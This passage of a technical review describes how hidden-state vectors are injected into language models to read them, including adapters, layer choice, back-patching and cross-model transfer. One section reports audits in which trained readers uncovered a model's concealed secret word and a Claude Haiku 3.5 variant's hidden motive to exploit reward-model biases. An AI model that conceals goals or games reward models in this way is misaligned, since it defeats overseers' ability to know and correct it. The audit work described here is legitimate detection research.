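The two untrained injections used different prompts and layers, so we can't tell from the table whether replacing works better than adding. But training made far more difference than the choice of formula.

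### Subtracting an average first

Hidden states from very different texts can point in nearly the same direction because they share a large component. Suppose the average hidden state at some layer is (30, 40), and two particular states are (33, 36) and (27, 44). Their cosine similarity is 0.98. Subtracting the average removes most of each state's length and leaves the parts that differ, (3, −4) and (−3, 4), which point in opposite directions.

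Before injecting each hidden state, De Schamphelaere and colleagues therefore subtract a fixed average computed from ordinary text. They then rescale what remains so that it enters at full strength.

The choice of average determines what the subtraction removes. Pepper and colleagues built vectors for about 50,000 Wikipedia topics by running prompts such as "Tell me about bananas" and subtracting the average hidden state over all the topics. This removes what ordinary text has in common and whatever comes from the request itself, leaving mostly the topic.

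A difference between two hidden states needs no such correction, because the average cancels out. SAE features don't need it either, since they describe a change to a hidden state and not a complete state. De Schamphelaere and colleagues inject them without subtracting anything. Meng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a learned map A(x) = Wx + b, which they use to carry features from one model to another. Adding a feature v to a state h changes the map's output by

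A(h + v) − A(h) = Wv

so the offset b drops out and only W matters. This holds when the feature is added to an existing state. If it replaces the state, nothing else is left at that position, and an offset can be very useful.

### Learning the size and offset

Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter, a small map applied to each vector before injection, and kept the language model frozen. The prompt contains a question about what a placeholder means, and the adapter's output replaces the placeholder's token embedding. Each training example pairs a vector, normalized to length 1, with a short description. Gradient descent adjusts the adapter so that the model gives the description a higher probability. Most of their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose width is 4,096.

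They compared six forms of adapter. In the formulas, h is the vector to be injected, α is a learned number and b is a learned bias vector. U and V are tall, thin matrices with r columns each, and W is a full square matrix. The low-rank term UVᵀh depends only on h's components along r directions, and its output is a combination of r others, so it can change the vector's direction only in limited ways. The table gives the loss on held-out examples (lower is better), using r = 64 for the low-rank forms.

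| Adapter | Formula | Learned numbers | Loss on SAE features | Loss on topic vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | h | 0 | 4.83 | 3.86 |
| Scale only | αh | 1 | 4.54 | 3.52 |
| Scale and bias (scalar affine) | αh + b | 4,097 | 1.79 | 1.37 |
| Scale, bias and low-rank | αh + UVᵀh + b | 528,000 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Low-rank and bias | UVᵀh + b | 528,000 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Full-rank | Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.74 | 1.16 |

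The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the correct description. A loss of 4.83 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.8% per token, and a loss of 1.62 to about 20%.

On SAE features, learning the best single length barely helps, but adding the bias reduces the loss by 2.76, about 85% of the total possible improvement of 3.22. Keeping the original direction by including the αh term also helps, lowering the loss of the low-rank adapter with r = 4 from 2.00 to 1.69.

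The full-rank adapter overfits on SAE features. Its loss falls to 0.64 on the training data but is 1.74 on held-out features. Stopping training early doesn't solve this, because the adapter with scale, bias and a low-rank term already performs better after one pass through the data. On topic vectors, however, the full-rank adapter performs best of the six.

Pepper and colleagues attribute this to the number of dimensions the vectors occupy. About 200 dimensions account for more than 90% of the variance among topic vectors, while SAE features spread over nearly all 4,096. A full-rank map has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, but when the data are confined to 200 dimensions, only about 819,200 of them (200 × 4,096) have much effect. With SAE features, enough of them have an effect for the map to memorize individual examples.

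The topic vectors also had about 17 descriptions each, while each SAE feature had only one, which might have explained the difference in overfitting. To check, the researchers trained on topic vectors with one description each, and the held-out loss kept falling. They then trained on SAE features with six descriptions each, and the full-rank adapter still overfitted partway through the first pass.

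### From lower loss to better descriptions

Pepper and colleagues tested whether the model's written descriptions were accurate, since a lower loss doesn't guarantee that. For topic vectors, they searched all the topics for the one closest in meaning to the description. This was the correct topic 94% of the time with the full-rank adapter and about 1% of the time with no adapter.

Each of these figures counts the best of six attempts at different lengths. With a single attempt at the length used in training, the results were 83% and 0.04%. The improvement is very large either way, but 83% is closer to what someone would get with an unknown vector, because they would have no correct answer to help them pick the best attempt.

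For SAE features, the model wrote short texts that matched the description, and the hit rate is the share of these texts that activated the feature. In the table below, each method again had six attempts per vector.

| Adapter | Trained on | Hit rate on SAE features | Correct topic ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.1% | 1.3% |
| Scale and bias | SAE features | 46.1% | 8.7% |
| Scale, bias and low-rank | SAE features | 44.6% | 0.8% |
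| Scale and bias | topic vectors | 39.3% | 79.4% |
| Full-rank | topic vectors | 22.1% | 93.7% |

The full-rank adapter trained on topics does worse on SAE features than no adapter. An adapter with only a scale and a bias transfers better between topics and SAE features in both directions. That advantage was less consistent on Gemma-2-9B-IT, where every adapter trained on topic vectors had a lower hit rate on SAE features than the untrained method (17% to 26%, against 28.5%). The safest choice is an adapter trained on the same kind of vector it will read.

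Adapters can also produce better descriptions than the labels they were trained on. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the best adapter had a hit rate of 70%, compared with 50% for the original labels and 60% for the labels plus five paraphrases. Another language model wrote each label from a few examples, so individual labels contain errors. An adapter fitted to thousands of labels can average out some of the errors.

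Length matters less after training, but it still matters. More features get an accurate description at all six lengths than before training, but length still affects how specific the description is. At length 0.5, one feature was described as "Technical code documentation and explanatory text". At length 2.1, the same feature was described as a variable in CMake, a tool for building software, that holds the path to a library.

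### What the bias does

The bias is the same for every vector, so it can't contain information about any particular one. Pepper and colleagues isolated its effect by giving the adapter a vector of zeros, which leaves only the bias, b. An adapter trained on one set of SAE labels then produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". One trained on Wikipedia topics produced a description of the Russian composer of *Eugene Onegin*. Both outputs look like typical training labels with nothing to determine their subjects.

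They also trained an adapter on labels written entirely in capitals, and then varied the length of the input vector:

| Length | Descriptions in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

Input vectors of intermediate length produce the best descriptions. If the vector is too short, the bias outweighs it, and the output follows the format but contains little about the feature. Making the vector too long causes the output to lose the format and become less accurate.

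The bias therefore seems to work like a one-vector soft prompt that specifies what kind of answer the model should give. It might instead correct a mismatch between hidden states and token embeddings by moving each vector into the region where the first layer's inputs normally lie. If it mainly did this, vectors from different source layers would probably need different biases, but a single adapter trained on features from all 32 layers did slightly better than 32 separate ones. Pepper and colleagues consider this consistent with the soft-prompt explanation, though they also suggest that the layers may simply share a geometry.

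Norm-matched addition, h + |h| × v / |v|, has the same algebraic form as scale and bias. The placeholder's hidden state h is the bias, and its norm |h| is the scale. But no one has fitted that bias to the task, which may be part of why untrained models do so poorly with this method.

The bias can lower the loss on tokens that are predictable from a label's style without making the vector any easier to read, so the 85% figure isn't the share of a description's information that the bias supplies. The topic test is more informative, because only the vector can identify the topic. With scale and bias, the rate of correct topics on Llama rose from about 1% to 79%, although the adapter only rescales and shifts the input vectors, without changing their relative directions. The frozen model must therefore already have had most of the ability to decode these vectors.

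Fine-tuning the model itself gave similar results. When Pepper and colleagues trained small updates to the model's weights on the same data, it identified 82% of topics, compared with 83% for the full-rank adapter with the model frozen. On one set of SAE features, fine-tuning had a hit rate of 62%, compared with 59% for scale and bias.

Other models needed more than a scale and a bias. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, a scale-and-bias adapter identified 47% of topics, while a full-rank adapter identified 81%. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, they identified 8% and 53%. Adding a low-rank term to the scale-and-bias adapter raised Qwen's result to 51%, so many of its topic vectors became readable only after the adapter had changed their directions.

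## Choosing the layer to read from and the layer to inject into

Every injection requires choosing a source layer, which determines what the vector contains, and an injection layer, which determines which parts of the receiving model process it. Many experiments set both to the same number, which makes it hard to tell which choice caused a bad result. The same layer number also falls at different relative depths in models with different numbers of layers, so researchers often give depth as a percentage. For example, layer 20 of a 40-layer model is at 50% depth.

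### What hidden states contain at different depths

A state from the first few layers contains little more than its own token, because the token has not yet absorbed its context. When a word is split into several tokens, one of the first things the last token absorbs is the rest of the word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) used activation patching to trace this to layer 1 of Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model. There, attention carries a signal from the word's earlier tokens to its last token, and the multilayer perceptron then combines that signal with the last token's embedding.

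When a word is split into several tokens, the model needs a few layers to combine them into something recognizable as a word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 English words that Llama2-7B splits into several tokens, and made nonsense words by shuffling the pieces. They tested whether a simple classifier could use the hidden state at the last token to tell real words from nonsense ones. Its accuracy was barely above chance in the first layers, rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. With the hidden state at the second-to-last token, it reached only 61%, so the classifier was not just detecting pieces that often occur together.

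Late states have a different problem. The last layer has to predict the next token, so information about that token replaces information about the current one. After "the United States", the next word might be "of" or "has", and the name of the country's largest city is little help in predicting it.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues broke down the results of their attribute test on GPT-J by source layer. Prompts such as "The largest city in x" consistently outperformed linear probes in early layers, and matched or outperformed them in middle layers. Almost all the cases where probes did better were in late layers. The attribute must still be in the state in those cases, since a probe can find it, but the receiving model no longer extracts it easily. The researchers suggest that a learned map might help with late states, though they didn't test one.

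Next-token predictions become readable in later layers than attributes do. Before layer 10, the arrow prompt did badly, performing about level with the logit lens and slightly worse than the tuned lens. From layer 10 upwards it beat both, with its largest gain (up to 98%) at layers 18 to 22.

Chen and colleagues also got better readings from later source layers in their text-adventure test. A likely reason is that whether a door is open depends on the whole scene, so the model needs more layers to carry that information to the word "door".

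The best layer also depends on the token. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) studied questions that require two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model can answer by going from "Imagine" to John Lennon, then to Yoko Ono. The researchers injected hidden states into a prompt that asks for a description of a person or thing, and recorded the first source layer from which the model named each answer. The table covers questions that the models answered correctly. Each cell gives the average first layer, followed by the share of questions for which the answer appeared.

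| Model | Layers | Intermediate answer, read at "Imagine" | Intermediate answer, read at the last token | Final answer, read at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (56%) | 15.3 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
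| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (75%) | 11.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (73%) | 12.2 (66%) | 13.5 (77%) |

The best place to read the intermediate answer is the last token of "Imagine", in roughly the first third of the layers. At the end of the question, the same answer appears in later layers and, in five of the six models, less often. The percentages are generous, because Biran and colleagues tried every injection layer and sampled three texts for each.

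### Sweeps with trained readers

A trained reader can take vectors from several depths, which makes source layers easier to compare. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on states from 25%, 50% and 75% depth, with the layer number written in the prompt. It answered classification questions about equally well at all three depths and at 33% and 66%, which were not in its training data. It did much worse at 0% and 10%. States from those depths contain less of the relevant information and are also unlike anything in the reader's training, and the test can't separate the effects of these two differences.

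Depth mattered more on harder tasks. Karvonen and colleagues also had the reader extract secrets from models trained to conceal them, such as a word that the model hints at but never says. The reader did better with states from 50% depth than with states from 75% depth on all three of these tasks.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a finer sweep of layers on Qwen3-8B, in which every reader received the same amount of training. The best single layer was layer 22, at 62% depth, which scored 0.025 higher than layer 18 on the paper's benchmark. Chance on this benchmark is zero, and a reader trained with the original recipe scored 0.244. Supplying states from layers 21 to 25 together raised the score by 0.05 and helped most on tasks that compare two models.

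Using five layers also means using five vectors per token. The same researchers found that hallucinations fell as they supplied vectors from more token positions, so part of the gain may come from the number of vectors rather than the choice of layers. The extra vectors also make prompts longer, which can slow training. The researchers therefore note that a single layer at about 65% depth gets most of the benefit, although the best depth may differ between models and uses.

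An average over many tasks can hide the fact that some information is readable only at certain depths. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive was to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. A reader trained on states from just before the midpoint mentioned this motive in its descriptions. Readers trained at two-thirds depth often mentioned specific biases but never the motive.

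Someone who read from two-thirds depth, which is close to the best depth in the Qwen3-8B sweep, would have missed the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the earlier layer because previous work had found a feature for reward-model bias there and none at later layers. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no such findings to guide the choice, which is a good reason to read from several depths.

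### Why late injection fails

Counting layers shows why placeholder contamination gets worse when the vector enters later. Suppose the placeholder is the letter "x", the model has L layers, and the vector enters after layer ℓ′:

1. Layers 1 to ℓ′ process "x" as an ordinary letter.
2. The vector replaces the hidden state at "x" after layer ℓ′.
3. The next token in the text starts again from layer 1. In layers 1 to ℓ′, its attention reads states that come from the letter.
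4. From layer ℓ′ + 1 onwards, its attention reads states that come from the vector.

Later tokens therefore get information about the letter in the first ℓ′ layers and about the vector in the remaining L − ℓ′ layers. In a 40-layer model, they get information about the vector in 37 layers if it is injected after layer 3, and in 10 layers if it is injected after layer 30.

A second problem with late injection is that few layers remain to carry the vector's information to the end of the prompt and use it. Neither problem affects a single token predicted at the placeholder's own position, because the vector is already there. The logit lens can therefore inject at the last layer and still produce a sensible next token.

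Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the injection layer in their text-adventure test on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, averaging over source layers. Accuracy was generally higher when they injected the vector before layer 20, in the first quarter of the model's 80 layers. They suggest that a vector injected later can't pass its information to the last token in time.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues varied the source and injection layers independently in their attribute test. Success was highest when both were early or middle layers, and it fell when either was late. They attribute the fall at late injection layers to contamination, since the answer could come up to 20 tokens after the placeholder. But having too few layers left after the injection would produce the same pattern, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

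Their results on descriptions of people and things are harder to interpret because the researchers changed the source and injection layers together. They tentatively attributed the decline after about layer 5 to contamination, but it could also come from the source states, if these were already starting to encode the next token.

Individual examples show contamination, but not for every name or in every model. With Vicuna 13B, "Dwayne Johnson" produced correct descriptions from layers 3 to 6, then "Abbreviation for the United States" at layer 7 and descriptions of a variable from layer 8. Descriptions of "James Bond" stayed correct until layer 10, where the model described a variable for the number of a film in the James Bond series, mixing the vector's content with the placeholder's. The description of "Queen Victoria" was still correct at layer 10, as were those for all the Pythia 12B examples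 that reached that layer.

To find the cause of a decline like this, a researcher can fix the injection layer near the bottom of the model and vary the source layer, then fix the source layer and vary the injection layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also suggest trying a different placeholder, or injecting at several layers or tokens at once, but left these tests to future work.

### Why token embeddings are a special case

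Replacing the token embedding avoids contamination completely, but it sends the vector through the lowest layers, which normally receive only token embeddings. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an untrained copy of a model a state from a middle-to-late layer in place of an embedding, the copy wrote nonsense. They attributed this to the model never having received such a vector in that position.

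*Building Better Activation Oracles* hypothesizes that injecting after the second layer works better than replacing the embedding because the residual stream is by then in the right coordinate system. The paper reports that the cosine similarity between hidden states is very low across the first layer and fairly stable from one layer to the next after that.

The first layer could have such a large effect if the token embedding is short compared with the update that the layer adds. Suppose the embedding has norm 1 and the first layer adds an update of norm 5 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the state before and after the update is 1/√26, or about 0.20. If the second layer then adds an update of norm 1, again at right angles, the similarity across that layer is √26/√27, or about 0.98, because the running sum is now much longer than the update.

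Karvonen and colleagues compared injecting after the first transformer layer with injecting after the second. They number layers from 0, so their "layer 0" is the output of the first transformer layer, not the token embedding. On Llama-3.3-70B, injecting after the first layer instead of the second reduced performance by 1% to 11% across three tasks, and training loss was about 10% lower with the second layer. On Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT, the choice made no significant difference to training loss, and they didn't compare task performance. LatentQA, the earlier method they built on, had worked best with injection after the first layer. The choice between the first and second layers therefore seems to matter only for some models. The comparison didn't test injection at the token embeddings.

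There is also evidence that embeddings and deeper states have a lot in common. Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words, such as "cats", into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They then found the embedding in the vocabulary that best matched the hidden state at the last piece. In Llama2-7B, this was usually the embedding of the original word from layer 8 onwards, with a peak of over 80% at layer 15. When they introduced typing errors instead, the hidden state still matched the correctly spelled word for about 40% of the words.

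These results are compatible with low cosine similarity. For example, a state might have a similarity of 0.15 with the embedding for "cats" and 0.05 with the embeddings for other words. "Cats" would then be the best match, even though the state would point in a very different direction from every embedding.

Kaplan and colleagues showed that an unmodified model can use hidden states as input. They ran Llama2-7B on words that it splits into several tokens, took the hidden state at each word's last token, and put it in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time, although it had never received such vectors as input during training. It succeeded less often with vectors from earlier or later layers.

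The model could not repeat 22.6% of the words, whichever layer the vector came from. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent these as whole words. But a reading can also fail because the prompt doesn't suit the vector, as *Future Lens* showed.

The same approach can also add words to a model's vocabulary without updating its parameters. Each added word takes one vector instead of several tokens, which makes the sequence shorter and faster to process. On English Wikipedia text, the model could read and generate the new words, and its predictions were as good as before or slightly better.

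Kaplan and colleagues succeeded with an untrained model where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got nonsense, but Kaplan's task was much easier. The model only had to repeat a word, and the best vectors came from layers 5 to 7 of 32. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used states from much deeper layers and asked for a full description. The two studies' vectors may also have differed in length.

The mismatch is also fairly easy to correct. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, the scale-and-bias adapter was enough for a frozen Llama model to read most topic vectors as token embeddings.

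### Sending later states back to earlier layers

Reading usually moves a vector into a different prompt. Back-patching, which Biran and colleagues introduced, keeps the prompt the same and moves the vector down. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on a question and save the hidden state at some token after a late layer.
2. Run the model on the same question again, and put the saved state at the same token after an earlier layer.
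3. Let the remaining layers finish and read the answer.

The state then passes through some of the layers a second time, which gives the model more computation without any new parameters.

Biran and colleagues designed the method of moving a state from a later layer to an earlier one to explain a specific failure. A model may correctly state that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, but still fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". They hypothesized that the model identifies Lennon only after the layers that could have supplied the second fact. Moving the state to an earlier layer could let those layers use it.

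Back-patching can correct some of a model's wrong answers to questions that combine two facts the model can recall separately. For up to 66% of the questions the model had answered wrong, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This is an upper limit on what the method could achieve in practice, because a 32-layer model has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and picking a successful pair requires already knowing the answer.

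The evidence that the first step happens too late is mixed. In four of the six models, the intermediate answer appeared later on average in questions the model got wrong. The largest delay was in LLaMA 3 8B, from layer 8.9 to 11.9. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier in those questions.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) gives a different explanation. Early layers recall several entities that might be relevant, and later layers select an answer from among them, so the model does not need to complete the two steps in order. A wrong answer can result when the early layers recall the right entity too weakly. On this account, back-patching helps because a deeper state makes that recall stronger.

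The figures from Biran and colleagues are consistent with this. In three of their six models, the intermediate answer became readable later on average than the final answer, when both were read at the last token. But the averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't establish which answer became readable first for any one question.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had tried a related repair on Vicuna 13B, using questions such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". They copied the hidden state at the end of the question, where the model may have identified Microsoft, to the token just before "the company". The model then completed "The current CEO of" with that state as the subject. It answered 50% of 46 questions correctly, compared with 20% without the intervention and 36% with a prompt to think step by step.

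The comparison is biased towards the intervention, because it counted as correct if any pair of layers worked, while the other methods had one attempt each. The other methods also had only 20 tokens for their answers, which leaves little room for step-by-step reasoning. The pattern across layers is more useful. States from most source layers worked, but they worked best when injected at layers 6 to 16 of 40. The researchers think a new subject comes too late in the later layers, because the model has already processed "The current CEO of" and copied the result to the end of the prompt.

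Models can also learn to use their own final states as input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao and colleagues (2024) fed a model's last hidden state back in place of the next token's embedding. This lets the model take several steps of reasoning without writing them out. They trained the model in stages, starting with written reasoning and gradually replacing the written steps with hidden states. When trained without these stages, the model did no better than one trained to answer without reasoning.

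### How far the layers share a representation

Chen and colleagues hypothesized that a transformer has a unified representation across its layers, which would make the choice of injection layer fairly unimportant. Back-patching and the word-repetition test support part of this hypothesis, because early layers could use states from deeper in the model without extra training. Chen and colleagues' method also depends on the hypothesis, since it injects states from any depth at layer 3.

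But the results vary too much with depth for the strong version to be right. Biran and colleagues found the intermediate answer in late states almost only when they injected those states after the final layer, which amounts to using the logit lens. When they injected the same states lower down, the model rarely named the answer. Late states seem to hold it in a form that the output step can use but earlier layers mostly can't.

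The evidence fits the view that layers partly share a representation, so a vector stays usable across a wide range of layers but is harder to read near the token embeddings and the output. For an unmodified model, a sensible starting point is to read from a layer in the first half for attributes of a name, or from a later layer for information that depends on a long context, and to inject at about layer 3. For a trained reader, reading from 50% to 65% depth and injecting after the second layer have the most support. The table lists common signs that one of these choices is wrong.

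| Symptom | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The description fits one word of a name but not the whole name | Source layer too early | Read from a later layer, at the last token of the name |
| The output predicts the following words but lacks facts about the subject | Source layer too late | Move the source layer towards the middle |
| The output describes a letter, a variable or a placeholder | Injection too late, so later tokens still attend to the placeholder | Inject within the first few layers, or replace the token embedding |
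| Very different vectors produce almost the same text | Injection too late, with too few layers left to use the vector | Inject in the first quarter of the model; if that fails, check the vector's length |
| The output is nonsense when the vector replaces a token embedding | The lowest layers can't use a deep state | Inject after the second or third layer, increase the vector's length, or train an adapter or reader |
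| The output gives specific details but not what connects them | The connecting information is readable at another depth | Read from several depths, including just before the midpoint |
| Results are good only when any pair of layers counts | The score includes many lucky attempts | Choose the layers on examples with known answers, then test that one pair on new examples |

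## Injecting vectors that come from another network

Most of the injected vectors so far came from the receiving model or a fine-tuned copy of it. Vectors from a separately trained network are harder to use. Training starts from random weights, so two networks can represent the same information in different directions, even if their hidden states have the same width. The rotated GPT-2 in nostalgebraist's thought experiment has the same problem. Researchers therefore usually put a learned map between the two networks, and the result depends heavily on what they train the map to do.

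### From a smaller language model to a larger one

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried using a stronger model to interpret a weaker one. They injected hidden states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, whose hidden states are wider (5,120 numbers instead of 4,096), and learned affine maps between the two models' layers.

In a test of next-token prediction with the arrow prompt, accuracy was highest when the source and injection layers were at matching depths, and injecting into an early layer of the larger model worked best. States at matching depths have probably gone through similar processing, so the map mainly has to convert one model's coordinates to the other's. A map from an early layer to a late one would also have to reproduce the computation of the layers in between, which an affine function can't do well.

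The researchers repeated their test with descriptions of people and things. When Vicuna 13B described subjects from Vicuna 7B's internal states, its descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia's than Vicuna 7B's own were, for both famous and obscure subjects. Some of this improvement may come from the larger model's ability to recall more facts about a subject once it has identified it.

Moving states to a larger model helped less with Pythia, because the smaller Pythia model already described its own states better than the larger one did. The researchers suggest that the larger model may be biased towards generating output at the expense of processing its input.

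### A close fit that the receiving model can't use

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested whether one model can use another's hidden states to answer questions. They gave Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M the same text and a question that required several steps of reasoning. They used a linear map to translate the smaller model's hidden states into the larger model's space, at two-thirds of each model's depth. The translated states closely matched the larger model's own, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.97.

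They then injected the translated states into the larger model and counted how many of 396 answers contained the correct word or phrase.

| What happened to the larger model's hidden states | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No injection | 8.8% |
| Replaced with the model's own states, as a check | 8.8% |
| Translated states added at low strength | 9.3% |
| Partly replaced with translated states | 4.9% |
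| Replaced with translated states | 0.3% |
| Replaced with translated states, length corrected | 0.8% |
| Replaced with translated states from a different question | 0.6% |
| Replaced with random vectors of the usual length | 0.0% |

The translated vectors had an average norm of 0.85, while the larger model's own states had a norm of about 69, because Zhang and Xin trained the map on states rescaled to norm 1. Multiplying the vectors by about 81 to correct this barely helped. Adding the vectors at low strength gave a small gain that could have been due to chance.

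A map can reach a cosine similarity of 0.97 and still fail in this way, because hidden states often share a large component. The two states in the earlier example, (33, 36) and (27, 44), have an average of (30, 40). A map that always outputs this average has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with both states, although its output contains nothing about either text. Zhang and Xin's map did better, explaining 88% of the variance. But the missing 12% could include whatever the later layers depend on, especially if a few extreme entries account for most of the variance. Belrose and colleagues found two such entries in Pythia 12B.

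This experiment is better evidence that a close fit can do harm than that models can't share useful states. The larger model had already read the whole text, so the smaller one had little to add, and even a written message from it didn't help (8.3%). Zhang and Xin also tested only one depth and one pair of weak models. Still, they showed that similarity measured outside the receiving model doesn't establish that the model can use a vector, which requires injecting the vector and measuring the output.

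### Images as input vectors

Images are a more extreme case, because the vectors come from a network that may never have processed text. A vision encoder divides an image into patches and produces a vector for each one. Researchers train a small map, called a projection, to convert each vector to the language model's width. The converted vectors enter the language model alongside the text's token embeddings.

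The training data consist of images with captions. Gradient descent adjusts the projection so that the language model gives the correct caption a higher probability. Both networks can stay frozen. The projection only has to produce vectors that the language model can use, whereas Zhang and Xin's map has to produce vectors that resemble something in the model.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, studied what such vectors look like inside 15 models. They trained nine of these themselves, combining three vision encoders with three frozen language models, and took six existing ones with up to 72 billion parameters. For each image vector, they looked for the closest matches in three ways:

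- They compared it with the model's token embeddings.
- They applied the logit lens.
- They compared it with hidden states that the language model had produced on about 3 million short image descriptions, saved at eight layers. This is the LatentLens method.

Another language model then judged whether any of the top five words related to the image. Averaged over models and layers, it found a related word for 32% of image vectors with token embeddings, 24% with the logit lens and 68% with LatentLens. The test is lenient, because a word also counts if it describes something elsewhere in the picture. But when Krojer and colleagues checked one model during training, the LatentLens figure was about 12% after the first 100 steps, so luck can't explain most of the 68%.

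The image vectors were usually closest to text states from the middle of the language model, even before passing through any of its layers. In many of the models, these input vectors best matched text states from layers 8 to 16. An input vector can therefore resemble the result of several layers of processing rather than a token embedding.

In the nine models with frozen networks, the image vectors often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their original direction until the middle layers, while text vectors often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Length may help explain this, because the image vectors were often 10 to 100 times as long as the text vectors. Krojer and colleagues instead suggest that the vision encoder has already combined information from across the image, so the image vectors need less processing in the early layers. Both explanations could be true. Image vectors don't have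 to change this little, though. In Qwen2-VL, whose language model was also trained on images, the similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.10.

Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the words they found affect what the models write. The layer matches also rely on cosine similarity, which can mislead, as it did with Pythia. In a November 2026 update, they reported that in three of the existing models, a few text states were the closest match for most image vectors, whatever the picture showed. Standardizing each dimension removed these false matches, and the share of interpretable vectors then stayed at roughly 50% to 80% across all layers.

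They also varied the training of one model to find out what makes image vectors readable. Replacing the three-layer projection with a single linear map or changing the random seed made almost no difference. But when they trained the projection only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, the share of interpretable vectors fell by 34 percentage points, and most of the remaining matches were generic words such as "upper" and "background". The image vectors seem to resemble descriptions because the captioning task required them to.

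The vision encoder's training mattered less for interpretability. One of the three encoders, DINOv2, was trained without text, and its vectors were still about as interpretable as those from the other two. But the captions generated from DINOv2's vectors were noticeably worse, so an interpretable vector doesn't necessarily contain everything the task needs.

### Whether a model reads its own states best

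If the main obstacle is a difference in coordinates, a model should be better than other models at describing its own vectors. Li, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) by fine-tuning several models to describe SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted each feature in place of a token embedding. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, they first passed the feature through a linear map trained together with the model.

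The first column of scores shows how well the descriptions matched existing labels. The other columns show how well a description predicted where the vector was active in real text, for kinds of vector that weren't in the training data. All scores are out of 100.

| Model that writes the description | SAE features | Hidden states | Differences between hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the source model) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
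| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map starting from random numbers | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map first fitted to hidden states | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| None (label of the most similar training feature) | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B described its own vectors better than Qwen3-8B or the much larger Llama model did. But its close relative Llama-3-8B described them equally well, so the advantage seems to come from shared coordinates rather than anything like self-knowledge.

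The two results for Llama-3.1-70B support this. Fitting the map to hidden states before the main training raised the score on hidden states from 12.6 to 33.8. The same kind of fit was useless by itself in the Pythia experiment, but it can evidently be a good starting point if the receiving model then learns to use the translated vectors.

Reading another model's vectors may be easier than the gap on hidden states suggests. Qwen's map was trained only on SAE features, and Pepper and colleagues found that a flexible map trained on one kind of vector can transfer poorly to another.

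More varied training closes most of the gap. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses Qwen3-4B to answer questions about hidden states from Llama, Gemma and Yi models. An adapter converts each hidden state into several input vectors. The researchers first train the adapter so that the frozen Qwen model can reconstruct the source text, then fine-tune the adapter and Qwen on questions and answers.

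When given hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, the Qwen model produced answers that scored 0.369 for similarity in meaning to the correct answers, compared with 0.379 when Llama was given its own states. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.388, so a larger model can make up for being unrelated to the source. An adapter with random weights did no better than no adapter, so the extra input vectors alone don't help.

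A model's main advantage with its own vectors is therefore that it needs less training data. In the test by Li, Guo and colleagues, training on 0.8% of the features brought Llama-3.1-8B to 71% of its final score for matching labels, and Qwen3-8B to 35% of its own.

Shared coordinates can't explain one of their other results, which involved no injected vectors. They trained models to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer to a question would change if a hint were removed. Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama-3.1-8B. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no advantage for self-prediction in a similar test, in which Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to predict their own and each other's behaviour. Whether models have special access to facts about their own behaviour remains unsettled.

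### Models that pass each other activations

Language models that work together usually exchange text, which takes time to generate and reduces each hidden state to a single token. Several groups have tried passing the hidden states directly.

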